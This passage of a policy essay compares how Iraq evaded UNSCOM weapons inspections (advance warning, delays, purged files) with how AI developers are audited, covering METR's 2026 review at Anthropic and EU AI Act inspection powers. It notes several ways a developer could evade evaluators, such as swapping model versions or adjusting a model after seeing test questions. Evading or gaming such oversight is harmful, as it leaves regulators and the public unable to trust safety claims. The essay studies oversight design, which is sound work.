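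UNSCOM described the wider pattern in its January 1999 annex on obstruction. During the 1997 inspections, its teams regularly found missing files, cleaned-out rooms and wiped computers. UNSCOM had come to expect that Iraq would block an inspection rather than let it find anything banned. Inspectors looking for weapons and documents increasingly found evidence of obstruction instead.

### Iraq's reasons

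Iraq said it was protecting its sovereignty, its dignity and the safety of its leaders. UNSCOM had accepted part of this argument in 1994, when it promised to exercise its rights with respect for Iraq's legitimate concerns about sovereignty and security. Iraq also objected to the number of Americans and Britons on the teams, and to the American U-2 that photographed the country for UNSCOM, calling the aircraft a spy plane. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq's intelligence service believed all foreigners were spying on Saddam Hussein's security or seeking military secrets.

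The security argument was strongest at the bases of the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam. A map of those buildings or a list of their guards would have helped anyone planning to kill him. But UNSCOM had good reasons to go there. Photographs from 1991 showed Special Republican Guard vehicles moving nuclear equipment, and one of its majors had hidden missile parts at his villa. Because the people who protected Saddam had also helped hide the weapons programs, inspectors could not investigate the concealment without getting close to his security. UNSCOM's own annex calls the friction at these sites "in some ways understandable".

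The same argument is much weaker for the ministries of agriculture and irrigation. Iraq pointed out that UNSCOM had asked to enter a ministry's headquarters only twice in five years. That may explain why Iraq considered the requests an insult, but not why a search for documents had to wait 17 days.

Burning the files is also hard to defend as a security measure, because it left Iraq unable to prove that they were innocent. A guard unit might have wanted to keep foreigners from reading its duty rosters, but it could have shown the inspectors enough of each file to prove what it was, as a host under the Chemical Weapons Convention is supposed to do when it withholds something.

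### What inspectors could see from outside

UNSCOM responded to delays mainly by surrounding the site. Inspectors photographed the exits, helicopters hovered over the perimeter, and from late summer 1991 the U-2 photographed places that UNSCOM chose. UNSCOM could keep the U-2's film, but it could not keep the satellite photographs that governments showed it.

Surveillance of a site could make delay useless for hiding a missile launcher or a large machine, because staff would have had to drive it past a camera. Surveillance protected files much less. A fire may leave smoke and ash, as it did in 1996 and 1997, but wiping a computer leaves nothing that can be seen from a helicopter.

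Watching one site could also reveal activity at others. In June 1996, while inspectors stood outside the Guard bases, the U-2 photographed vehicles and other movement at security compounds near the presidential areas. UNSCOM again saw convoys move in response to its inspections in 1997 and took this as evidence that Iraq was still hiding something. The pictures did not show what was in the vehicles. Iraq may have been moving files or weapons parts, or nervous bodyguards may have been moving men and equipment when inspectors appeared nearby.

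Old photographs were sometimes more useful, because Iraq could not change them by delaying inspectors. For years, Iraq maintained that it had destroyed its banned missile launchers in July 1991. UNSCOM checked pictures from that month and found that it had not, and in August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October. Iraq also declared that ten vehicles had carried missile equipment to a remote site called Al Alam in July 1991. The photographs showed more than 100 vehicles, and Iraq never explained the others. However, the photographs could not show where the vehicles' loads had gone since.

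UNSCOM found this kind of evidence more persuasive than the Security Council's members did. In its account of its concealment investigation, the commission admitted that blocked and delayed inspections had lost effectiveness and credibility, and had produced only circumstantial information while causing considerable political damage.

### The Air Force document

In July 1998, an UNSCOM team searched Iraqi Air Force headquarters for records of how Iraq had made, stored and disposed of its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had long denied that such records existed. The inspectors found one that listed the "special weapons" Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s.

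Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector immediately. But members of the team had already written down some of its figures, which indicated that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs during the war than it had declared.

The difference mattered because UNSCOM's accounts began with Iraq's own figures. To work out how many chemical weapons remained in 1991, UNSCOM had subtracted the number Iraq said it had used from the number Iraq said it had made. If Iraq had used 6,000 fewer bombs than it said, up to 6,000 more might have been left over. The document showed that one of these basic numbers was unreliable, but it did not prove that Iraq still had the bombs. Iraq might have destroyed them without records or given a false figure for some other reason.

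Iraq had had seven years to remove this record. But to clean a headquarters, staff have to know which of its many files are incriminating. They must recognize, for example, that a table of bombs used in the 1980s contradicts a declaration that a different office wrote in the 1990s. A missile crew already knows what it has to hide. Paper can therefore be removed quickly only if the host has already identified which papers are incriminating.

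The Security Council demanded that Iraq return the document. In August 1998, Iraq suspended cooperation with inspectors, and in December the United States and Britain bombed the country. When UNSCOM wrote its report in January 1999, Iraq had still not returned the document.

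## Iraq's advance intelligence on inspection targets

Iraqi guards could delay UNSCOM's inspectors only at the gate. To give sites more time, Iraq's intelligence services tried to learn in advance where the inspectors were going. Former Iraqi officials have described bugged hotel rooms, intercepted calls, attempts to recruit inspectors and coded radio messages to sites. A former inspector accused Russia, France and China of passing information to Iraq. There is good evidence that Iraq tried to learn the targets, and fairly good evidence that its escorts warned sites shortly before a team arrived. The case against the foreign governments is much weaker because it relies on unpublished intelligence reports.

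### Who the witnesses were

Most of what outsiders know about Iraq's surveillance comes from the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, and much of that comes from interviews with detained officials. The report often identifies a witness only by his former job, so readers cannot check his account. Its chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* acknowledges that some detainees played down their own roles to avoid prosecution, although others spoke fairly candidly.

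Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, led the investigation as Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI). He wrote in his opening message (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004) that Saddam Hussein kept even senior aides uncertain about what was going on, so an official who told investigators something false might have believed it. This is a bigger problem for claims about Saddam's plans than for claims about surveillance, because a signals officer knows whether his own unit bugged hotel rooms, although he may exaggerate how much it learned.

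Captured documents would be better evidence, but the few that newspapers and blogs have discussed do not show that Iraq learned of a target in advance. The Washington Times (2006) quoted a memo of 15 December 2002 by an Iraqi intelligence agent posing as an escort for UN inspectors. He wrote that Russian and Turkish scientists at one site had to hide when the inspectors visited. The memo supports the claim that intelligence officers worked as escorts, but the scientists may have had only a few minutes' warning.

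The Captain's Quarters blog post *another example of iraqi cooperation* discusses a letter that Iraqi intelligence sent to general managers and senior officials in March 1997. According to the post, the letter ordered them to purge their records of anything that could help UNSCOM. If that reading is right, Iraq did not always need to know a target in advance, because an office that had already removed its sensitive files would be ready for inspectors on any day.

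| Claim | Main source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officers travelled with every convoy | A former senior official, with some support from the 2002 memo | Strong |
| Iraq tried to recruit inspectors | Saddam's secretary and two former security officers | Strong |
| Iraq bugged hotel rooms and intercepted calls in the 1990s | A former signals intelligence officer | Fairly strong |
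| Escorts warned sites by coded radio | A former officer of the Special Security Organization | Fairly strong |
| Recruited inspectors gave away targets | The same officer, without names or cases | Unproven |
| Russia, France or China passed information to Iraq | A former inspector, citing unpublished reports | Unproven |

### From the hotel to the gate

The Iraqi Intelligence Service was in charge of watching the inspectors. Its counterintelligence branch ran more than 40 businesses, including hotels, restaurants, souvenir shops and truck service centres, to collect information on foreigners, according to The Washington Times (2004).

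A former signals branch officer told the Iraq Survey Group that his colleagues bugged hotel rooms, eavesdropped on conversations, intercepted phone calls and monitored radio traffic from fixed posts and vehicles. They wanted to identify spies and work out which site the inspectors would visit next. Even if nobody in a hotel room named the next site, a microphone there might pick up missile specialists discussing their work, which would narrow the list of possible targets.

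Iraq's next chance to learn the target came when the inspectors were on the road. Iraqi escorts travelled with every convoy, and in UNSCOM's time their cars carried equipment for listening to the inspectors' radios. The Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam, also assigned officers to inspection teams. One of its former officers said that when such an escort learned the target, he alerted the site by walkie-talkie in a prearranged code. His counterpart there could then use any means to keep the team out until the staff had finished cleaning.

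Delays at the gate made even a short warning useful. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector, said that Iraq had a standard procedure for evacuating material within 15 minutes. If an escort recognized the route 20 minutes before the convoy arrived, and guards then held the team for an hour, the staff would have 80 minutes. That was enough time to remove files chosen in advance, but not to dismantle a production line.

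Iraq got earlier warning from the notice it required for helicopter flights. The Special Security Organization unit that coordinated the flight plans also warned the government about UN flights, so Iraqi security learned the flight schedule through a legitimate safety arrangement.

Iraq also tried to recruit inspectors, who would know the target before the escorts did. Abd Hamid Mahmud, Saddam's secretary, told investigators that Saddam had ordered the intelligence service to recruit inspectors, especially Americans, by offering them favourable business deals once they left the UN. The service assigned Tariq Aziz and an Iraqi-American to approach one particular American. The former Special Security Organization officer said his agency did recruit sources on inspection teams. But the Iraq Survey Group does not name any inspector who accepted, or any inspection that one revealed to Iraq.

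Iraq gained some foreknowledge without spying. Duelfer points out that years of inspections had taught Iraqi officials how outsiders examined their country. In 1994, an Iraqi minister asked why Americans always attacked buildings. Iraqi officials had understood that foreign analysts identified buildings in photographs and gave each one a function, so they took important equipment out of those buildings and scattered it where analysts would not recognize it.

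### The accusations against Russia, France and China

Ritter, a former Marine Corps intelligence officer who had helped carry out INF inspections in the Soviet Union, made the most detailed accusations. He worked for UNSCOM, with interruptions, from 1991 until he resigned in August 1998. In an interview two months later (Ritter and Sutterlin 1998, *Yale-UN Oral History*), he said that Russia sent some inspectors solely to collect information. He said Russian embassy officials kept visiting UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad to question these inspectors, and then briefed Aziz.

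Ritter also said that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors reported to their governments on what they saw at UNSCOM's briefing centre in Bahrain, and that those governments passed the information to Iraq. He said American and British security reports showed France giving Iraq information and Russia advising Iraqi intelligence on how to defeat UNSCOM.

Ritter was in a good position to see embassy officials visit inspectors. But he did not explain how he knew what the officials later told Aziz, and he did not identify an inspection that failed because a government had revealed the target. He praised two Russian colleagues by name and said that neither had passed information to Iraq. He also said that inspectors from every country briefed their governments privately, so evidence that an inspector reported to the Russian or French government does not prove that the information reached Iraq.

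Richard Butler, UNSCOM's second chairman, made many complaints about Russia in an interview for the *Yale-UN Oral History* (Butler and Sutterlin, 2001), but he did not accuse it of revealing inspection targets. He said that Russia had deceived the Security Council about UNSCOM's activities and repeatedly brought him lists of things to do for Iraq. He also said that Russia had insisted he take Russian staff into his own office to watch him, and that he had accepted one. The interview was mainly about other matters, so the omission proves little.

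Butler considered Ritter unreliable. He said Ritter had insisted in 1997 and 1998 that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but later told the public that Iraq had been free of them since 1995. The reversal concerned weapons rather than leaks, but it is a reason to seek corroboration for Ritter's other claims.

The other published evidence does not provide that support. The Washington Times reported in 2006 that a captured Iraqi memo described Russia's ambassador relaying military intelligence to Saddam's aides around the time of the 2003 invasion. If the memo is accurate, it shows that Russia was willing to help Iraq in this way, but not that it had leaked inspection targets in the 1990s. One item he relayed, that allied forces would not enter Baghdad until a particular American division arrived, was wrong.

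Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that France and Russia used inspectors as spies for their own ends, which is different from warning Iraq of inspections. A former IAEA inspector, writing in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, lists France among the governments that gave inspectors excellent intelligence on where to look. One part of a government could have helped UNSCOM while another helped Iraq, but nobody has documented this.

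The evidence about UN staff is no better. The Iraq Survey Group reports that Iraqi intelligence "developed penetrations within the UN" to learn inspection plans, but does not give any source's office, rank or nationality. The claim seems to come from a foreign government rather than an Iraqi witness. Ritter thought the IAEA was careless with secrets. For example, he said an Egyptian official's embassy would pass everything on to Iraq, but he described no actual leak and later conceded that the agency's security "wasn't that bad".

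### How UNSCOM protected its targets

UNSCOM chose its targets in New York and trained its teams in Bahrain, so that inspectors did not have to plan in hotels that Iraq controlled. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran a briefing centre in Bahrain called Gateway, where teams could see American satellite photographs within hours of their being taken. The centre's existence was not really secret, since the Iraqi embassy stood just across a lagoon from it.

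Within UNSCOM, only the planners of an inspection were supposed to know its target. When UNSCOM asked the United States to photograph a site it planned to inspect, it restricted access to those pictures too. Ritter refused to file written reports on his most sensitive inspections and instead briefed the chairman directly.

Ritter described how he ran a no-notice inspection. His team flew into Baghdad, so Iraq knew it was there and went on alert. That evening he told Iraqi officials to be ready at eight the next morning for three groups, each with six vehicles and 18 people. He refused to say where they were going or whether they would stay overnight.

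When the convoy set off, only Ritter and perhaps one or two others knew the destination. The rest of the team learned where to drive from sealed envelopes they opened on the road. Ritter told them what to search for only after they had surrounded the site. The Iraqi escorts followed until the convoy turned towards the site, then raced ahead to block it. When this secrecy worked, Iraq knew an inspection was coming but had only minutes to learn where.

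UNSCOM also used Iraq's internal warnings as evidence. Ritter placed observers where they could note number plates, passing vehicles and when an Iraqi official picked up a radio. If one man made a call as another answered elsewhere, the team could connect the two and ask what they had in common. UNSCOM sometimes visited sites where it expected to find nothing, to see how Iraq reacted. A warning might let Iraq save the files at one building but show UNSCOM which guards and trucks Iraq used to hide things.

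Secrecy made the inspections harder to carry out and defend. The United States did not allow inspectors to take U-2 photographs into Iraq, so some teams had to navigate with hand-drawn maps. Ritter said he broke this rule many times. UNSCOM also could not tell the Security Council exactly what it was looking for, because it did not trust three of the Council's permanent members. When Iraq blocked a team and called the inspection a provocation, UNSCOM could give only a vague answer.

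### The spying scandal

UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own and depended on a few governments to help it defeat Iraq's intelligence service. Ritter said the most important positions on inspection teams went mainly to Americans and Britons because their countries had the best experts. From July 1995 the US Department of Defense paid his salary.

That same month, UNSCOM began working closely with Israeli military intelligence, which had experience hunting moving targets. Inspectors took rolls of U-2 film to Israel and studied them with Israeli analysts. Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, had been nervous about approaching Israel. According to Ritter, he warned, "If this gets out, we're dead."

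A separate operation caused the scandal. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial equipment that recorded the coded radio traffic of Saddam's security forces, according to officials quoted in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. Besides helping UNSCOM trace hidden equipment, the recordings could help someone find Saddam.

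Ekeus maintained that the UN, not the United States, had controlled the operation. Ritter agreed about the early years, but said that in March 1998 the United States pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw their support, then took over the eavesdropping in April with Butler's approval. Global Policy Forum records that by July the system was largely automatic and the Americans could listen from a distance. Time reported that an American military intelligence operative had entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team in March 1998.

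The story broke in January 1999. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) quotes Butler's reply: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not!" The American government also denied misusing the inspections but confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the radio traffic. Vest and Madsen noted that newspapers and magazines disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how. The New York Times described a single CIA spy setting up a listening device, while Time described several military intelligence operatives planting bugs.

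In March, the Washington Post reported a more damaging operation, in which the United States had spied without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected information unrelated to banned weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Ekeus, Butler and Kofi Annan all denied knowing about it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been unaware of the spying, but insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

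These revelations seem to have been only part of the reason UNSCOM ended, although Vest and Madsen blamed them for its end. Iraq had declared on 19 December 1998, before the scandal, that UNSCOM would never return, and its vice president had called it a "commission of spies". The scandal gave that accusation some substance and made it harder for other governments to argue for UNSCOM's return. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but Iraq did not let UNMOVIC's inspectors in for nearly three more years.

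### UNMOVIC's own warning

When inspections resumed in November 2002, Iraq watched the inspectors more openly, with as many as five escorts for each one. The British government's *British dossier on Iraq*, published early in 2003, claimed that Iraq was also bugging them, with surveillance equipment "all over the hotels and offices" that UN staff were using. Fox News' *British Report Says Iraq Taps Phones and Rooms of Inspectors* noted that the dossier contained no documentation to support its claims.

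The Iraq Survey Group later reported nearly the opposite. It found that the signals branch had not bugged UNMOVIC's rooms or intercepted its calls, and that escorts had left their listening equipment behind because they feared the inspectors would find it. The Group's account is more convincing because it could question Iraqi intelligence officers after the war.

Iraqi intelligence may still have warned sites in other ways. Information from a foreign government suggested that Iraqi intelligence had instructions to contact sites before UNMOVIC arrived. But in at least one case, in November 2002, UNMOVIC itself told a site's chief about a visit beforehand. A manager who expects inspectors may therefore have learned of the visit from the inspectors' own organization.

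### What a standing source does to detection

The effect of a leak depends heavily on whether it compromises inspections one at a time or all together. The earlier detection formula assumed that inspections were independent. Under that assumption, 20 inspections that each have a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation have an 88 per cent chance of catching it at least once.

Suppose that each inspection has its own even chance of leaking, perhaps because an escort recognizes the route half the time, and that a leaked inspection never finds anything. Each visit then has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the overall chance of detection falls to 64 per cent. In general, if q is the chance that an unleaked inspection succeeds, L is the chance of a leak and n is the number of inspections,

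D = 1 − (1 − (1 − L)q)^n

Now suppose instead that the host either has a permanent source in the planning office, who reveals every target, or has no source at all. If the two possibilities are equally likely, half the time the inspectors have the full 88 per cent chance and half the time they have none. Their overall chance is 44 per cent:

D = (1 − L) × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

| Inspections | No leaks | Each inspection leaks half the time | Even chance of a permanent source |
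|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 44% |
| 40 | 99% | 87% | 49% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 99% | Just under 50% |

In both leak models, half of all inspections leak on average. More visits can make up for leaks that occur independently, but if there is an even chance that a permanent source reveals every inspection, more visits cannot raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent.

Limiting who knows the targets helps more. If a separate group plans ten of the 20 inspections and the source cannot learn its targets, the chance of detection rises from 44 to 76 per cent. Protecting only five inspections raises it to 64 per cent. This supports Ritter's use of sealed envelopes, although they would not have helped if the source was one of the few people who knew what was inside.

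The 44 per cent figure reflects the inspectors' uncertainty about whether the host has a source. In this model, a host that knows it has a source faces no risk of detection, while a host without one faces an 88 per cent risk.

The model overstates the effect of a leak because it assumes that the host always has time to clean the site and knows what to remove. Uranium particles could remain at a site even after the host had an hour's warning. At Air Force headquarters in 1998, an Iraqi brigadier failed to hide an incriminating document even though the inspectors waited outside for more than an hour, and a court sent him to prison.

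The possibility of a permanent source also makes it harder for an innocent host to clear itself. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a country has banned weapons, and 20 inspections find none. If leaks are impossible, the analyst should lower that estimate to 11 per cent. If there is an even chance that a violator would have a permanent source, the estimate should fall only to 36 per cent, and no number of clean inspections can bring it below 33 per cent. If the analyst is 90 per cent sure that a violator would have a source, the estimate can never fall below 47 per cent.

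### What Iraq was hiding

Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in July 1991. Saddam had ordered his son-in-law Hussein Kamel to do this because the inspections were more thorough than Saddam had expected. The lack of records of the destruction prolonged the sanctions, and one of Saddam's advisers later said that the decision had done Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

Iraq still had much to hide after that summer. Until 1995, its security services protected special metals for uranium centrifuges and the documents that ended up on the chicken farm. Iraq did not admit to making biological agents until July 1995. UNSCOM's suspicions were therefore correct for several years after Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons.

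Later, Iraqi staff increasingly removed records and the regime's own secrets before inspections. Former officers of the Special Security Organization said they hid Saddam's orders, documents about his family, staff lists, war plans, financial data, and files on prisoners and human rights abuses. Some officers kept this material at home until the inspectors had gone. The military industry hid evidence that it had bought conventional arms from Russia, Belarus and the former Yugoslavia in breach of sanctions.

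Saddam also feared for his life. A former senior official said Saddam believed inspectors could pinpoint his position for American bombers. When a team came to a Baath Party headquarters in late 1998, he ordered the staff to keep the inspectors out so they would not learn where he was. On another occasion, he left a presidential site through the back gate as UNMOVIC inspectors arrived.

Some of the later concealment did involve banned weapons, mainly the records about them. After UNSCOM found the Air Force document, Saddam set up a committee to purge the military industry's records of past programmes. Its staff destroyed spare copies of documents that Iraq had already declared and continued to hide others that might cause trouble. An intelligence agent kept a locked box of financial papers that were too valuable to burn but would have been awkward to declare.

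### How the concealment misled analysts

Iraq hid lists of bodyguards and moved its air-defence equipment around to protect it from cruise missiles. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Western intelligence services found it difficult to tell such security measures from the concealment of weapons. Aziz said that the committee in charge of dealing with the inspectors never thought the equipment movements would seem suspicious.

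The CIA later examined its own mistakes in *Misreading Intentions*, a retrospective that Time excerpted. It concluded that after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraqi leaders decided they could not keep up widespread deception and large weapons programmes under sanctions, and began to disclose more. But Iraq had so often cheated and then retreated when caught that inspectors and analysts found its new statements hard to believe. The CIA called this a liability of intelligence analysis: once analysts know that a country is good at deception, that knowledge strongly affects how they judge everything else.

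Analysts had some reason to remain suspicious. The purges of records show that Iraq's new openness had limits, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam intended to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. But analysts mistakenly treated continued concealment as evidence of continued stockpiles. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of stockpiles, although it did not rule out a militarily insignificant number of weapons.

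Inspectors who had seen the obstruction firsthand made the same mistake. Ritter said in October 1998 that his teams would have found weapons if Iraq had let them in. In July 2001 Butler still insisted that Iraq had not disarmed. By then Ritter had changed his mind about the weapons, and Butler held that against him.

Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Anyone who believed that Iraq knew the targets in advance could dismiss a clean result at any site. In autumn 2002, Saddam asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of Iraq's military industry, could not see why the United States would make such threats without irrefutable information, and he began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something.

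## How much notice AI developers get before an audit

Iraq used spies and listening devices to find out what inspectors wanted to see. AI developers usually know what auditors want to see, because most audits are voluntary and both sides agree on dates, subjects and access beforehand. Since August 2026, European officials have had the power to inspect some AI companies' premises without notice, but only inside the European Union. A dishonest developer with advance notice could destroy most digital evidence, because staff can delete it in minutes.

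### Tests before release

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests some new AI models before their public release, and private evaluators do similar work. The developer in effect sets the date, because testing cannot begin until it hands over the model. The testers choose their own questions, but the developer usually knows the subjects, such as hacking or biological weapons. The developer has no general duty to preserve anything before testing begins, and it can withhold whatever it has not agreed to share.

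The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to run these tests on some new models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. In the detection formula from the first section, a short test leaves the evidence intact but lowers the chance that testers will recognize it.

A developer could also submit one version of a model and release another. UNSCOM faced a similar problem when it let Iraq choose where to present its missiles, so it tagged each one. Testers need an equivalent, such as a cryptographic commitment that fixes which version they examined.

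Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a broader promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Under it, each company still negotiates dates and access with auditors it has chosen.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, audited Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between August and October 2026. The audit is one of the best documented in AI.

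METR had often worked from documents alone. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal account of the risks its models posed in August. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

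An auditor in this position can test a company's reasoning but has to take most of the data on trust. For example, in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One weakness was an internal survey on the use of AI models, which METR thought gave little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

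The new arrangement gave METR much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people at the company. METR took no payment. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors.

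*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic knew long in advance when METR would be there, but it could hardly have known every question, and it may have had almost no notice before METR looked at a particular set of figures. METR's position resembled that of the American inspectors who lived outside the Votkinsk missile plant. But METR was using Anthropic's hardware, so Anthropic could presumably have tracked what the evaluators opened.

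METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The main restriction was on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

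The redactions did not stop METR from stating its conclusions, but they made those conclusions hard for others to check. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled.

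Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, infers that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published part. This may be true, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it. The public cannot tell whether a second team of experts would have read the same data differently.

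METR's access also showed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

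The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR might not have caught deliberate falsification. After reviewing an Anthropic pilot report in 2025, it acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR's access in 2026 made falsification harder, because false figures would have had to agree with the test scores, the computing records and the accounts of about 15 employees. A country cheating under New START would also have had to keep its false records consistent, but the other country could check them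 against its own satellite photographs, whereas METR depended on records that Anthropic kept.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can weigh a cylinder and compare the result with the operator's declaration. If an AI developer has declared only that its risks are low, auditors have no specific entry to check, however little notice they give.

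### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission's AI Office one set of powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and another over finished products, which the Act calls AI systems.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can get three warnings before the AI Office tests its model. The first is a request for documents from the European Commission, which *Article 91* requires to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. The Office must first consult a board of member states, and it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The formal request for access must then state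 its purpose, reasons and deadline.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission decides in each case how long the developer has, so there is no standard notice period. The period starts on the next working day. The developer can ask for more time, but the Commission must first consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. These detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

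Evaluators' access can be as deep as METR's or deeper. The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that run it, and every level of access that employees have. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read the first day's questions and adjust the model before the second day. Turning off the logs hides the evaluators' choices during the test, much as New START teams kept their choice of missile secret until they reached the base.

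The powers over products come closer to an arms inspection. In 2026, the European Union amended the Act to put the AI Office in charge of most products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The amendment also gave the Office the same powers as the national authorities that check whether goods on sale meet EU rules. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lists these powers, which include unannounced on-site inspections and obtaining samples under a cover identity. Digital Policy Alert records that the Office could use them from 2 August 2026.

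The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the inspection procedure. Officials can enter business premises, examine and copy data, question staff, and seal rooms and records. They must explain the purpose of an inspection when they carry it out, but do not have to tell the company beforehand. The Office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, but it can inspect before opening one.

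Some people outside the Office still learn about an inspection early, because the Office must tell the national authority in advance and may need a court's permission in some countries. Each extra person who knows the target is a possible source of foreknowledge, as UNSCOM found.

A company that refuses entry may face the police and a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day, or €150 million for a 30-day refusal. A developer might consider that worth paying if the inspectors would otherwise find something that could cost it billions.

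The right of entry also applies only within the EU. Officials can demand documents wherever a company stores them, but they cannot enter an office in California or a data centre in Texas. The right is also limited to products, since Articles 91 and 92, which cover the underlying models, give no right to enter a building. Both sets of powers were only about four months old in December 2026, so there was little experience of how they would work.

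American state laws rely more on self-reporting. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but allows 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law lets state officials test a model at a developer's office without warning.

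| Audit | Who picks the date | Who picks what to examine | What the developer must keep meanwhile | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The developer, by handing over the model | The testers, within agreed subjects | No general duty | Whatever it has not agreed to share |
| METR at Anthropic | Both sides, in advance | METR, within its access | No known duty | Non-public information, from the published report |
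| EU document request | The Commission, with a deadline | The Commission | No automatic freeze | Little, without risking a fine |
| EU model test | The Commission, with a deadline | The Commission | No automatic freeze | Nothing the test needs |
| EU inspection of premises | The AI Office, without notice | The AI Office | Anything under seal or a retention order | Entry to premises outside the EU |
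| California's SB 53 | No inspections | The developer writes the reports | Unredacted originals, for five years | Trade secrets and security details, from public versions |

### How quickly digital evidence disappears

Agence Europe compared the inspection powers in a draft of the EU amendment with those in competition law, which officials use to search companies for evidence of price-fixing. A person needs little warning to destroy a digital record. In 2024, the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee, after learning that one such search was under way, had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor.

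The time needed to clean up evidence varies greatly with the type of evidence. The figures below are rough estimates for a developer whose staff already know what they want to hide.

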